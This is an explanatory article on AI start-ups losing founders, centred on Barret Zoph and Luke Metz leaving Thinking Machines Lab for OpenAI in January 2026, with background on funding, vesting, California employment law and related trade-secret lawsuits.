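# AI start-ups that lose their founders, and the 2026 return of Thinking Machines co-founders to OpenAI

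## Thinking Machines Lab, its founders and the terms used

On 14 January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco AI start-up they had co-founded less than a year earlier, and returned to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A third co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had returned to Meta in October 2025. Several commentators took the departures as a sign that start-ups founded by people from the largest AI companies can raise enormous sums and still fail to keep their founders. By December 2026 Zoph and Metz had left OpenAI, and Tulloch had left Meta.

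Mira Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She had joined OpenAI in 2018, became its chief technology officer in 2022, and ran the company for three days in November 2023 after the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. She resigned in September 2024. Veeravalli (2026) writes in *Thinking Machines Lab*, a company profile for the venture firm Contrary, that Murati was raising money within a month of leaving. People close to her said that she had no clear product in mind then. She focused on recruiting researchers, especially from OpenAI. According to one former employee, people there who liked research were having to do product work.

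Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted 29 employees at the launch and identified at least seven who had worked at OpenAI. Others came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and the French company Mistral. Veeravalli gives a higher figure for OpenAI, 20 of roughly 30, and the business-technology site Verdict also says about 20. If the higher count is right, about two-thirds of the first staff came from OpenAI, which already knew what they could do.

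Thinking Machines Lab said on its website that it aimed to make AI systems easier to understand and customize, publish much of its research and code, and build models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields such as science and programming. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose in its charter. Murati's weighted vote on the board gives her a majority on any question, so her co-founders could not outvote her on the company's direction.

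### The six founders

Six people count as co-founders, and the same six names appear in Veeravalli's profile and on *Thinking Machines*, a page about the company by its investor Lightspeed. The "founding team" is a wider group that includes early researchers and engineers. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) describe Sam Schoenholz, who went to OpenAI with Zoph and Metz, as a member of the founding team but not officially a co-founder. Press counts of how many "founders" left in January 2026 therefore vary between two and three.

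| Co-founder | Role at the launch | Main earlier employers |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Chief executive | Tesla (2013–2016), Leap Motion (2016–2018), OpenAI (2018–2024) |
| John Schulman | Chief scientist | OpenAI (co-founder, 2015–2024), Anthropic (2024–2025) |
| Barret Zoph | Chief technology officer | Information Sciences Institute, Google Brain, OpenAI (vice president of research) |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | OpenAI (vice president of research, working on safety) |
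| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | Goldman Sachs (2010–2012), Meta (2012–2023), OpenAI (2023–2024) |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | Google Brain, OpenAI (research scientist) |

All six had worked at OpenAI, but some had other former employers they could return to. Zoph had been a staff research scientist at Google Brain, at the time one of Google's main AI research groups, according to a short Stanford HAI biography, *Barret Zoph*. Metz worked there too. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) gave Google Brain as their affiliation in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, a paper on learned algorithms for training other models.

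Tulloch is the clearest example of a co-founder whose career was mainly outside OpenAI. According to The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*, he worked at Meta for more than eleven years, from April 2012 to September 2023, and then at OpenAI for only thirteen months. When he left Thinking Machines for Meta, he returned to the company where he had spent most of his career.

Schulman helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left in August 2024 for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. He left Anthropic before Thinking Machines Lab launched, after what Goldman says was five months.

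### Two billion dollars and one product

In July 2025 the company confirmed a seed round of about $2 billion. A seed round is normally a start-up's first and smallest sale of shares to outside investors. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, calls this one the largest ever. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street took part. The government of Albania, where Murati was born, had to amend its budget to invest $10 million.

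Press reports give the company's valuation in this round as either $10 billion or $12 billion. A valuation is the price investors put on the whole company when they buy part of it. The two figures are consistent with the same deal. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) puts the value before the investment at $10 billion, and the $2 billion of new cash brings it to $12 billion. The new investors would then own about a sixth of the company. Someone with a tenth of the shares would have been worth $1.2 billion on paper, but could not have turned that into money until the company listed on a stock exchange, sold itself, or let staff sell some of their shares privately.

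By November 2025 Murati was discussing a further round at a valuation of about $50 billion, roughly four times the July valuation. In the week of the departures, Alex Heath reported in his newsletter Sources that the company had been struggling for a couple of months to raise the money (*Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*).

Its product at that point was Tinker, a service for fine-tuning language models. The developer of a large model first trains it on a huge general body of text, which is the expensive part. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples from one field to make the model better at a particular job. Anyone can fine-tune an "open-weight" model, one whose developer has released its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for download, but in practice this takes a cluster of specialized chips and engineers who can keep it running.

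Tinker takes over that second part. The customer chooses an open-weight model, such as one from Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen family, and writes the training procedure in ordinary Python on a laptop. Thinking Machines Lab runs the job on its own machines, spreads it over many chips and restarts it when hardware fails. To keep costs down, it uses a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so that several customers can share the same hardware. Veeravalli cites a Stanford group that used Tinker to train a Llama model on chemistry problems and raised its accuracy from 15% to 50%.

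Tinker opened on 1 October 2025 as a free private trial. Thinking Machines Lab's post *Tinker* announced the end of the waiting list, which SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025) dates to 12 December. Veeravalli's profile, updated at the end of January 2026, still lists Tinker as having a waiting list and the company as having no revenue. The waiting list had ended by then, and the company may already have had revenue, since the December post directs customers to a price list. However, Tinker had been open to the public for only five weeks when Zoph and Metz left, and the models it fine-tuned came from other companies. Thinking Machines released the first model of its own in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

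According to Verdict, investors paid so much because of the founding team. Veeravalli stresses what the company might become, a layer of infrastructure on which others train their models, and compares the bet with Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Both may have influenced investors, but they invested in July 2025, three months before Tinker came out, when outsiders could examine only a plan and a list of names. It seems likely that the names mattered most. A founder who leaves such a company takes away part of what the investors thought they were buying, which is less true of a founder who leaves a business with customers.

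### Terms

Verdict calls companies of this kind "spin-offs". In corporate finance, a spin-off is usually a division that a parent company separates from itself by giving the division's shares to its own shareholders. Writers on AI use the word more loosely to mean a start-up founded by people who have just left a larger AI company, whether or not that company owns any of it.

The press uses "neolab" (two words in Kahn and Goldman) for a young, heavily funded start-up that does research on the most advanced AI and has few or no products. Thinking Machines Lab was both a spin-off and a neolab in January 2026. Perplexity, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and been an intern at Google, is also a spin-off, but it is not a neolab because it built its business around a search product. The incumbents are the established developers with large revenue or computing power, mainly OpenAI, Google and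 Meta, and by 2026 also Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

A boomerang hire is a person rehired by a former employer. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were boomerang hires at OpenAI, and Tulloch was one at Meta. A founder who joins an incumbent for the first time is an ordinary recruit, even if the loss to the start-up is the same. We can therefore learn little about such founders from research on rehired employees.

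An acqui-hire is a deal that a company makes mainly to obtain another company's people. The buyer may purchase the whole start-up and drop its product, or it may pay to license the technology and hire the founders and much of the staff, leaving the start-up to continue without them. Either way, money goes to the start-up or its shareholders. Verdict uses the term loosely for Meta's recruitment of Tulloch, since it describes a rejected offer but no completed deal between Meta and Thinking Machines Lab. The distinction matters a lot to investors because they can recover their money through an acqui-hire but get nothing from a resignation.

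Any of these moves can look like a trend when the people are famous. Checking whether it is one requires the base rate, which is how often the same move happens among all founders of AI labs or of start-ups in general.

Vesting is the schedule on which founders and employees earn their shares. In American start-ups it usually runs for four years with a one-year "cliff". An employee with a grant of 480,000 shares, for example, earns nothing until her first anniversary, when she earns a quarter of the grant, or 120,000 shares. After that she earns 10,000 a month until the end of the fourth year. If she leaves after two and a half years, she keeps 300,000 and forfeits the rest.

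On that schedule, a founder whose vesting began in February 2025 would have had no vested shares in mid-January 2026. Founders often negotiate better terms, including credit for work done before the first investment, so this calculation does not establish what Zoph or Metz gave up. It does show why vesting gives people little reason to stay in the first year. They have earned little or no stock, and a rich competitor can offer to replace the stake in a private company's future that they forfeit. Kahn and Goldman report that Google and Meta have given AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, which the recipients can sometimes turn into cash within months.

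### Why staff can leave for a competitor

Many American states allow non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some period after leaving, but California does not enforce them. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business, a rule that dates from 1872. Since 2024, state law has also banned employers from putting non-compete clauses in employment contracts, and it treats them as void even if the employee signed in another state. Thinking Machines Lab, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, within about an hour's drive of one another, so a researcher can leave one and start at another the next day without moving house.

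As an exception, a person who sells a business, or all of his shares in one, can make a binding promise not to compete with the buyer. So a founder who sells the company may be barred from competing with it for years, while a co-founder who simply resigns can compete immediately.

Trade-secret law applies to everybody. A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In an AI company, that could cover unreleased code, the mix of data behind a model, or the results of experiments that cost millions of dollars to run. Under both state and federal law, a company can sue a former employee who takes such material and the new employer that uses it. Prosecutors can also bring charges. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer, downloaded files from Google's self-driving-car project before leaving to found a start-up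 that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and received a presidential pardon the following year.

California courts have refused to let employers use trade secret law to get the effect of a non-compete. In some other states, a judge can block a move to a new job on the ground that it is so similar to the old one that the employee will "inevitably disclose" the former employer's secrets. A California appeals court rejected that doctrine in 2002. The former employer has to show that someone took, used or threatened to use a particular secret. Employees can still use their general skills in a new job. For a senior AI researcher, those include a good deal of judgement about which experiments are worth running, much of it learned at the former employer's expense.

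## What commentators argued in January 2026

Most commentary on Zoph and Metz's move appeared within two days. The writers agreed that Thinking Machines Lab had suffered a serious loss, but they drew different lessons, some of which need much more evidence than others.

### Founders who quit as a risk for investors

In *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, an article in the venture-capital newsletter Newcomer, Renbarger and Weber (2026) wrote that "founder quits for $100 million job offer" had until recently been far down a venture capitalist's list of worries. Thinking Machines Lab was trying to raise $4 billion to $5 billion when it lost its chief technology officer, and they expected the loss to deter potential investors. Several existing investors told The Information, a technology news site, that the announcement had taken them completely by surprise,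 although OpenAI said it had been working on the hires for weeks.

The bidding had also spread beyond the companies that train the largest models. Unnamed sources told Renbarger and Weber that Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, was making eight-figure offers and had won over one intern with a package worth $20 million.

Some investors had invested in both companies. Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor in Thinking Machines Lab, is also a major backer of OpenAI, according to Renbarger and Weber. In their view, such a firm is in effect giving two companies money to bid against each other for the same people. The firm's gain on one holding offsets its loss on the other only if the two stakes are of similar size. Suppose a departure takes $2 billion off the value of a start-up and adds $2 billion to the value of an incumbent. A firm that owns 10% of the start-up and 1% of the incumbent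 loses $200 million and gains $20 million. A firm that leads a start-up's first round usually owns a far larger share of it than of a company already worth hundreds of billions, so Andreessen Horowitz probably had good reason to want Zoph and Metz to stay.

Renbarger and Weber were unsure what the enormous pay offers meant. AI may have made a few researchers responsible for a much larger part of a company's value. Those researchers could then demand a much larger share of ownership, leaving less for investors and ordinary staff. Or pay may be high only because a bubble has inflated valuations. They thought the departures could be a sign of a bubble. Zoph and Metz "might simply have opted for the bird in hand", since founders who expected a young, well-funded start-up to justify its valuation would have had a strong reason to stay.

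This inference is weak, because a founder can think the valuation fair and still prefer to leave. Suppose a founder owns 2% of a start-up that has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $120 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. A valuation of $12 billion is then about right, and her stake is worth $240 million on average, but she has a nine-in-ten chance of getting nothing. An investor with fifty such bets can accept that risk. The founder has only one company, so she may sensibly prefer $60 million in shares that she can soon sell.

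Moving to OpenAI is also a poor way to escape an AI bubble. OpenAI's shares were private too, and its valuation of about $500 billion would have fallen if investors had lost their enthusiasm for AI. It instead rose to $852 billion by April 2026, according to *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), which Apple filed to begin a lawsuit against OpenAI. The choice of OpenAI over Thinking Machines Lab is some evidence about which company had better prospects, but very little about whether investors were overpaying for both.

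### Pay, computing power and products

Verdict made the broadest claim, arguing that spin-offs have no trouble raising money but lose their best people "within months to more stable incumbents", and that this seems to have become the norm. It attributed the departures mainly to pay, since top researchers are scarce and even a start-up with a huge valuation struggles to match what Meta can offer. The spin-offs it named were Thinking Machines Lab, H Company, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, the start-up of Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

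Even with $2 billion, Thinking Machines could not pay researchers enough, because it also had to buy computing power. A single $100 million package would have used up a twentieth of that money, whereas Meta takes in about $2 billion in revenue every four days.

In Fortune, Kahn and Goldman made the argument about pay more carefully by separating cash from shares. Neolabs cannot afford to give many employees cash packages in the high six or seven figures. They can give their founding teams shares that may one day be worth billions, but those shares are risky and hard to sell. Google and Meta shares are already publicly traded, and OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about listing within a year or two. An offer from OpenAI could therefore be smaller on paper than a founder's stake in Thinking Machines Lab and still be more attractive.

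Kahn and Goldman's next explanation was computing power. The incumbents often complain that they do not have enough of it, because they need the same chips to do research, train the next model and serve their customers. A neolab with few customers can use most of its chips for research, which should attract researchers. However, it may not get enough chips, since Nvidia gives priority to the customers that buy the most, and Google has chips of its own. The explanation is plausible in general, but Kahn and Goldman offer no evidence that Thinking Machines Lab was short of chips, and Nvidia's investment in the company is unlikely to have hurt its access to them.

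They also thought researchers might be leaving because the neolabs had few products and no clear plan. Sources supports this explanation. People close to Thinking Machines Lab told Heath that it lacked a clear product or business strategy, and he added that it had not been training its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model). Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had made notable progress with theirs in 2025. Researchers used to frequent releases may have grown impatient. Kahn and Goldman saw a possible hint of this in the reporting lines at OpenAI. Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, and Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph. None of them would report to the head of research, Mark Chen, which would have been strange if the three had mainly wanted more chips for basic research.

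The evidence for these explanations is thin. Kahn and Goldman took much of their evidence on both pay and products from the second-hand account of one unnamed former OpenAI researcher, who was in touch with staff at Thinking Machines Lab. This person said that the departures had more to do with money than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering people "insane packages" to return. The researcher also described frustration over the direction of the products, but said the company had recently resolved it, and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to spoil Murati's fundraising. Kahn and Goldman also described Tinker as a tightly controlled trial, although it was by then open to the public.

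The three explanations are also hard to tell apart. OpenAI had more cash, chips and products than Thinking Machines Lab, so a researcher who cared about any of these would have moved in the same direction. All three depend on the researchers having chosen to leave, but Murati told her staff that the company had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". If that was the real reason, his case has little to do with what neolabs can offer.

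### The choice of examples

On 15 January Heath wrote that the number of Anthropic co-founders who had quit was "still zero". Siegler, in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, wrote that every AI research lab except Anthropic seemed to be losing co-founders. Siegler, a former partner at GV, Google's venture-capital arm, disclosed that GV had invested in Thinking Machines Lab after he left.

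Both commentators treated Anthropic, the exception, as an aside, but it is a serious problem for Verdict's argument. It is a spin-off that kept its founders, and it is the most successful company of the kind Verdict was writing about. Verdict mentions it in the first paragraph as a household name but never considers it as a spin-off. Siegler also counted OpenAI itself among the labs that had lost co-founders. If he was right, the pattern was not limited to spin-offs.

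Verdict started with a company that had lost founders and then looked for others like it. By its own estimate, the industry has tens of thousands of start-ups, so anyone could find some that fit. To show that such losses are the norm, it needed to list the spin-offs founded in a given period and count how many still had their founders. None of the January articles includes such a count.

Even Verdict's list gives the claim little support. Perplexity and Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs are on it because their founders had left larger companies, and Verdict reports no founder leaving either start-up. It attributes the departures from H Company to "operational differences" and to investors with too much control, and does not mention a better offer from an incumbent. That leaves only Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence as spin-offs that lost founders to incumbents. Meta had tried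 to buy both before it hired a founder from each, so the two cases may be better evidence about Meta's recruiting in 2025 than about spin-offs.

Renbarger and Weber overstated the case of Safe Superintelligence by counting two departing founders instead of one. They wrote that Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman had both co-founded the company with Ilya Sutskever and then quit for Meta, but Friedman was not a co-founder. The company's three founders, Sutskever, Gross and Daniel Levy, announced it in June 2024. Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, was Gross's partner in a venture fund that invested in the company, and he joined Meta at about the same time as Gross. Kahn and Goldman made a less serious mistake, calling Zoph "Brett".

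The articles are also less independent than they look. On 17 January Siegler added an update about sources who complained that Thinking Machines Lab lacked "a clear product or business strategy". Heath had used exactly those words two days earlier. The complaint probably came from the same few people, though someone who read both articles might have taken it for two separate reports.

### Newcomer's forecast of a trade-secret lawsuit

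Renbarger and Weber also wrote that nobody had yet brought a major lawsuit accusing a leading AI researcher of stealing secrets, in the way that Google had pursued Anthony Levandowski and Uber, but that it was "probably only a matter of time".

The claim that there had been no such lawsuit was already doubtful. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information with them. It had also separately sued an engineer who had planned to join OpenAI.

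Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had pointed only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Lin allowed xAI to file a new version, which, according to Konduparty (2026), centred on a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, and what he had allegedly disclosed while OpenAI was recruiting him. She dismissed that version on 15 June and did not allow another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

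Less than a month later, on 10 July, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Biermann (2026), in *Apple’s trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene, hardware product*, compared the case in importance to Waymo v Uber, the civil suit over the files that Levandowski took. Tan had worked at Apple for 24 years and led product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch. He then co-founded io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI agreed to buy for about $6.5 billion in 2025, and became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Liu, an electrical engineer, joined OpenAI in January 2026.

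Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and used a flaw in its login system to download dozens of confidential files over several weeks while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that Tan told job applicants still at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell".

OpenAI denies that it has or wants any of Apple's secrets. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) includes messages in which Apple employees asked Liu, after he had left, to help them find files and remember design decisions. OpenAI blames Apple for his continuing access, saying Apple often fails to close people's accounts when they leave. OpenAI also published emails showing that its general counsel wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers the same evening Apple sent a warning in February, which Apple's complaint had said OpenAI never answered. He wrote mainly to ask why an outside lawyer claimed to have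 had a phone call with him that never took place. The lawyer had confused him with a former Apple employee.

At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring the use of Apple's information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less receptive to Apple's request to inspect every device that might hold its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Hours before the hearing, OpenAI had alleged that a person who left Apple for OpenAI and then returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential OpenAI files to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence for OpenAI's claims.

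On the day of the hearing, Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. Davila later set the trial for 19 July 2027, according to *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026).

Renbarger and Weber were right to expect a major lawsuit over secrets and departing staff, but they were writing about the knowledge of AI researchers, while Apple's claims concern the design and manufacture of devices. xAI's case, which failed, was closer to their forecast.

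The two cases suggest that a start-up has little legal protection when its founders leave. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that OpenAI's mass hiring from Apple was legal, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the people it hired took confidential documents and it was using them. A start-up whose founders leave with only what they know would probably do no better in court than xAI, so its investors cannot count on the courts to reduce the risk that Newcomer described.

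### Axios extends the argument to the incumbents

By August 2026 the incumbents were losing people too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a winner of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to Anthropic. Several researchers whom Meta had recruited at great expense had quickly left, some for OpenAI. Lilian Weng had just become the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab, saying the role was taking a toll on her health.

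These departures undermine Verdict's contrast between fragile spin-offs and stable incumbents. Google and Meta can pay as much as anyone and have enormous computing power, so senior researchers cannot have left them for lack of either. Researchers may change jobs often throughout the industry. If so, the contrast holds only if spin-offs lose their founders faster than incumbents lose people of similar standing.

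Axios reported that some researchers wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies listed on a stock exchange. In January, Kahn and Goldman had cited the coming listings to explain why people left neolabs, but the same motive could draw people away from Google and Meta, whose shares have traded for years. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission.

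Other researchers feared their bargaining power would not last, because AI systems might soon do more of the work of building AI. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said even very successful clients often asked what would happen if their luck changed. A researcher with this fear has reason to accept a large offer now, since there may not be another, and to doubt the value of shares in a neolab, because investors valued such companies largely for their researchers.

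Axios reported money as one motive, but researchers also said they cared about computing power, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Influence and freedom usually give founders reasons to stay, but they may have counted for less at Thinking Machines Lab because Murati had a controlling vote on the board.

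## Barret Zoph and Luke Metz return to OpenAI and leave again

On Monday 12 January 2026 Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz asked Murati to give Zoph the final say over technical decisions at Thinking Machines Lab. She replied that she was unhappy with how little he had been getting done. Two days later she fired him, and 58 minutes after she made his exit public, OpenAI announced that it had hired all three men.

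### The meeting on 12 January

Schoenholz asked for the meeting, according to Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a news report that a company-registration service reposted. In less than a year, the three had become deeply unhappy with the company's direction. It was slower to release products than OpenAI and other competitors, and it was struggling to raise more money. They had pressed Murati to make a deal with a larger company. Meta had discussed buying the start-up, and Murati had grown closer to Anthropic's chief executive, but no deal followed.

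This account does not mention pay, which Verdict described as the main reason for such departures. Pay may still have been a reason, since people who leave for money seldom tell their boss so. But the three also seem to have wanted either a sale or more control for Zoph. Because Murati had a majority on the board, they needed her agreement for either, and without it they could only leave.

Veeravalli writes that Zoph, by his own account, contacted Sam Altman about returning to OpenAI as early as October 2025, soon after Tulloch went back to Meta. Before the January meeting, the three had also been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving as a group.

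It is unclear how much of this Murati knew on the Monday. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, later told her staff that Zoph had said he was "considering leaving". No published account reports a similar warning from Metz or Schoenholz. Their resignations two days later surprised Murati, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

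### The announcements on 14 January

Murati told employees at a company-wide meeting on Wednesday that she had fired Zoph. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz each posted on Slack that they were quitting, a person familiar with the matter told The Information.

At 4:13 in the afternoon, Murati announced on X that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him as chief technology officer. Chintala, who had joined Thinking Machines Lab only in November, is one of the creators of PyTorch, free software that many AI researchers use to build and train their models. Murati called Chintala "a brilliant and seasoned leader" in the post, according to Finviz's *Barret Zoph reportedly fired from Thinking Machines by Mira Murati*.

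Simo's post followed at 5:11. She wrote that the hiring of Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had "been in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Zoph shared the post and added that he was "super excited".

OpenAI could hardly have agreed terms with three people and settled who would report to whom in 58 minutes. The firing therefore probably determined when Zoph left, but not whether he would. It also seems unlikely that OpenAI hired Zoph because he had suddenly lost his job, although the order of the two posts gave that impression.

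### Two accounts of the firing

Murati's explanation became public only through anonymous sources. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* reports that two of them told the journalist Kylie Robison that the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". The Information's source instead cited poor performance and speaking with competitors. Shopifreaks' *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (2026) quotes Murati as telling staff of "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues".

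Zoph and OpenAI replied more openly. Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he might leave, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. She responded to the talk of unethical conduct by writing, "We do not share these concerns." Alex Heath of Sources saw the memo, and Bloomberg quoted from it. Zoph replied in The Wall Street Journal, and The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* (2026) quotes him as saying Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company".

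| Claim | Who made it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Murati fired Zoph for "unethical conduct" | Two unnamed people, to Robison | Simo: OpenAI does not share the concern. Zoph: the company never gave him this reason |
| His work had been poor | Unnamed people, to The Information and The Wall Street Journal | Zoph: the company never gave him this reason either |
| He shared confidential information with competitors | One unnamed person, to Wired | Simo and Zoph answered the general charge of unethical conduct, not this one in particular |
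| He was already planning to leave | Simo, in her memo; Zoph, by name | Murati reportedly gave his talks with competitors as one reason for firing him |

Both sides say that Murati fired Zoph and that he had been talking to other companies. They disagree about whether he had done anything wrong and whether that was why she fired him.

Their statements are also narrower than they first appear. Zoph said that Thinking Machines Lab had never told him he was dismissed for performance or unethical conduct, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory". This covers only what the company told him. Murati could have given her employees a reason she had not given Zoph, in which case his statement and the reports of hers would both be accurate. Simo's sentence shows that OpenAI was content to hire him, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so.

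*被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Machine Heart), counts at least four versions of the firing that are not entirely consistent. It also summarizes a later Wired report on what the alleged misconduct probably was. In the summer of 2025, the company's leaders spoke to Zoph about a relationship with a colleague who, according to The Independent, did not report to him. Wired reported that over the following months the co-founders' working relationship broke down and Zoph began to approach other companies.

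If that was the misconduct, it does not explain the timing well. Murati had known about the matter for roughly half a year, but Zoph remained her chief technology officer until the week he told her he might leave. Still, an employer who already distrusted an executive would have good reason to dismiss him at once on learning that he might join a competitor, because he could keep seeing the company's research until his last day. The misconduct and his possible departure could both have led to the firing.

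The accusation about confidential information is the most serious and the least supported. It comes from a single unnamed person close to the company, and Wired could not check it with Zoph, according to 机器之心. The Decoder speculated that OpenAI would be "the obvious candidate" to have received the information, but Wired's source mentioned only competitors, without naming one, and Zoph was also in talks with Meta.

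The phrase could also cover acts of very different seriousness, from handing over unreleased code to telling a future employer that the start-up was struggling to raise money. The latter might still be a breach of confidence, but it would not be the theft of a technical secret. The accusation remains unproven, and none of the reports on Zoph's later move to Google mentions a lawsuit over it or a published finding against him.

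Employees in California are free to look for another job while they still have one, so talking to competitors is not in itself misconduct. Senior officers have stricter duties. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the state's supreme court held that a company president had breached his duty to the company by secretly helping a competitor recruit the company's staff while he was still in office. Such a case depends on who recruited whom. Veeravalli writes that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz held talks together, but that does not establish that Zoph persuaded the others to join him. According to the account that Infinity Compliance reposted, all three were unhappy.

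It is also unclear how firm Zoph's plans were on the Monday. Simo wrote in her memo that he was "considering" leaving. Zoph said in his own statement that the company had learned he "would be" leaving, and Shopifreaks summarized his position as giving notice. If he had given notice, Murati only hastened a departure that was already certain, but if he was still considering it, she might have kept him by agreeing to his request for more authority. The request suggests that he had not completely ruled out staying, although he may have expected her to refuse.

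People who spoke to the Journal said Zoph's job had already shrunk by then. After a break in the summer of 2025, he returned in July as a technical contributor with fewer responsibilities. Zoph responded that managers often go back to hands-on work, and that he had done so for two months and contributed to several projects. He also took time off in the winter for family reasons. If the Journal's sources are right, Thinking Machines Lab lost less of its day-to-day management in January than the title of chief technology officer implies.

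If Murati did fire Zoph for misconduct, his departure does little to show that neolabs cannot keep their founders. But the dispute is only about Zoph. Metz resigned, and no published account says Murati wanted him to leave. So even if her version is right, a co-founder chose to leave for OpenAI, and a member of the founding team went with him.

### The others who left

Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving by Thursday 15 January. Kahn and Goldman reported that Guy was going to OpenAI but did not say where O'Connell was going. The Decoder counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Guy account for those four, so O'Connell was evidently not going there.

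Heath reported on the same day that more employees were in talks with OpenAI, though he could not tell how many would leave. The report that Infinity Compliance reposted put the number at about nine, besides the first three. Those nine included people who had only received offers. If all nine had joined the first three at OpenAI, Thinking Machines would have lost about 12% of its staff of roughly 100.

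Heath found the week "eerily similar" to November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back, but he said the stakes were lower. Far fewer people were also involved. Most of Murati's staff stayed, at least at first, and they did not make their jobs conditional on Zoph as OpenAI's employees had on Altman. But only three of the six co-founders, Murati, Schulman and Weng, remained after January.

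People kept leaving Thinking Machines in the spring, and not all of them went to OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) reported that Devendra Chaplot left for xAI in March.

### What OpenAI hired them to do

It was odd for three researchers to work under Simo rather than Mark Chen, the head of research. Chen's staff develop OpenAI's models, while Simo's side of the company turns them into products and sells them.

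Zoph spent six years at Google Brain, where he was first author of two widely cited papers on neural architecture search, in which a program proposes designs for a neural network, researchers train and test each one, and the program learns from the scores to propose better designs. He also worked on the Switch Transformer, a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It used fewer than 3 billion of them to process any one piece of text, which kept down the cost of running it.

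Zoph first joined OpenAI in 2022 and became vice president of research in charge of post-training. A language model trained only on a large body of text can continue a passage, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is the further training that makes it a usable assistant. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers, people or software score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Zoph and Schulman helped build this part of ChatGPT.

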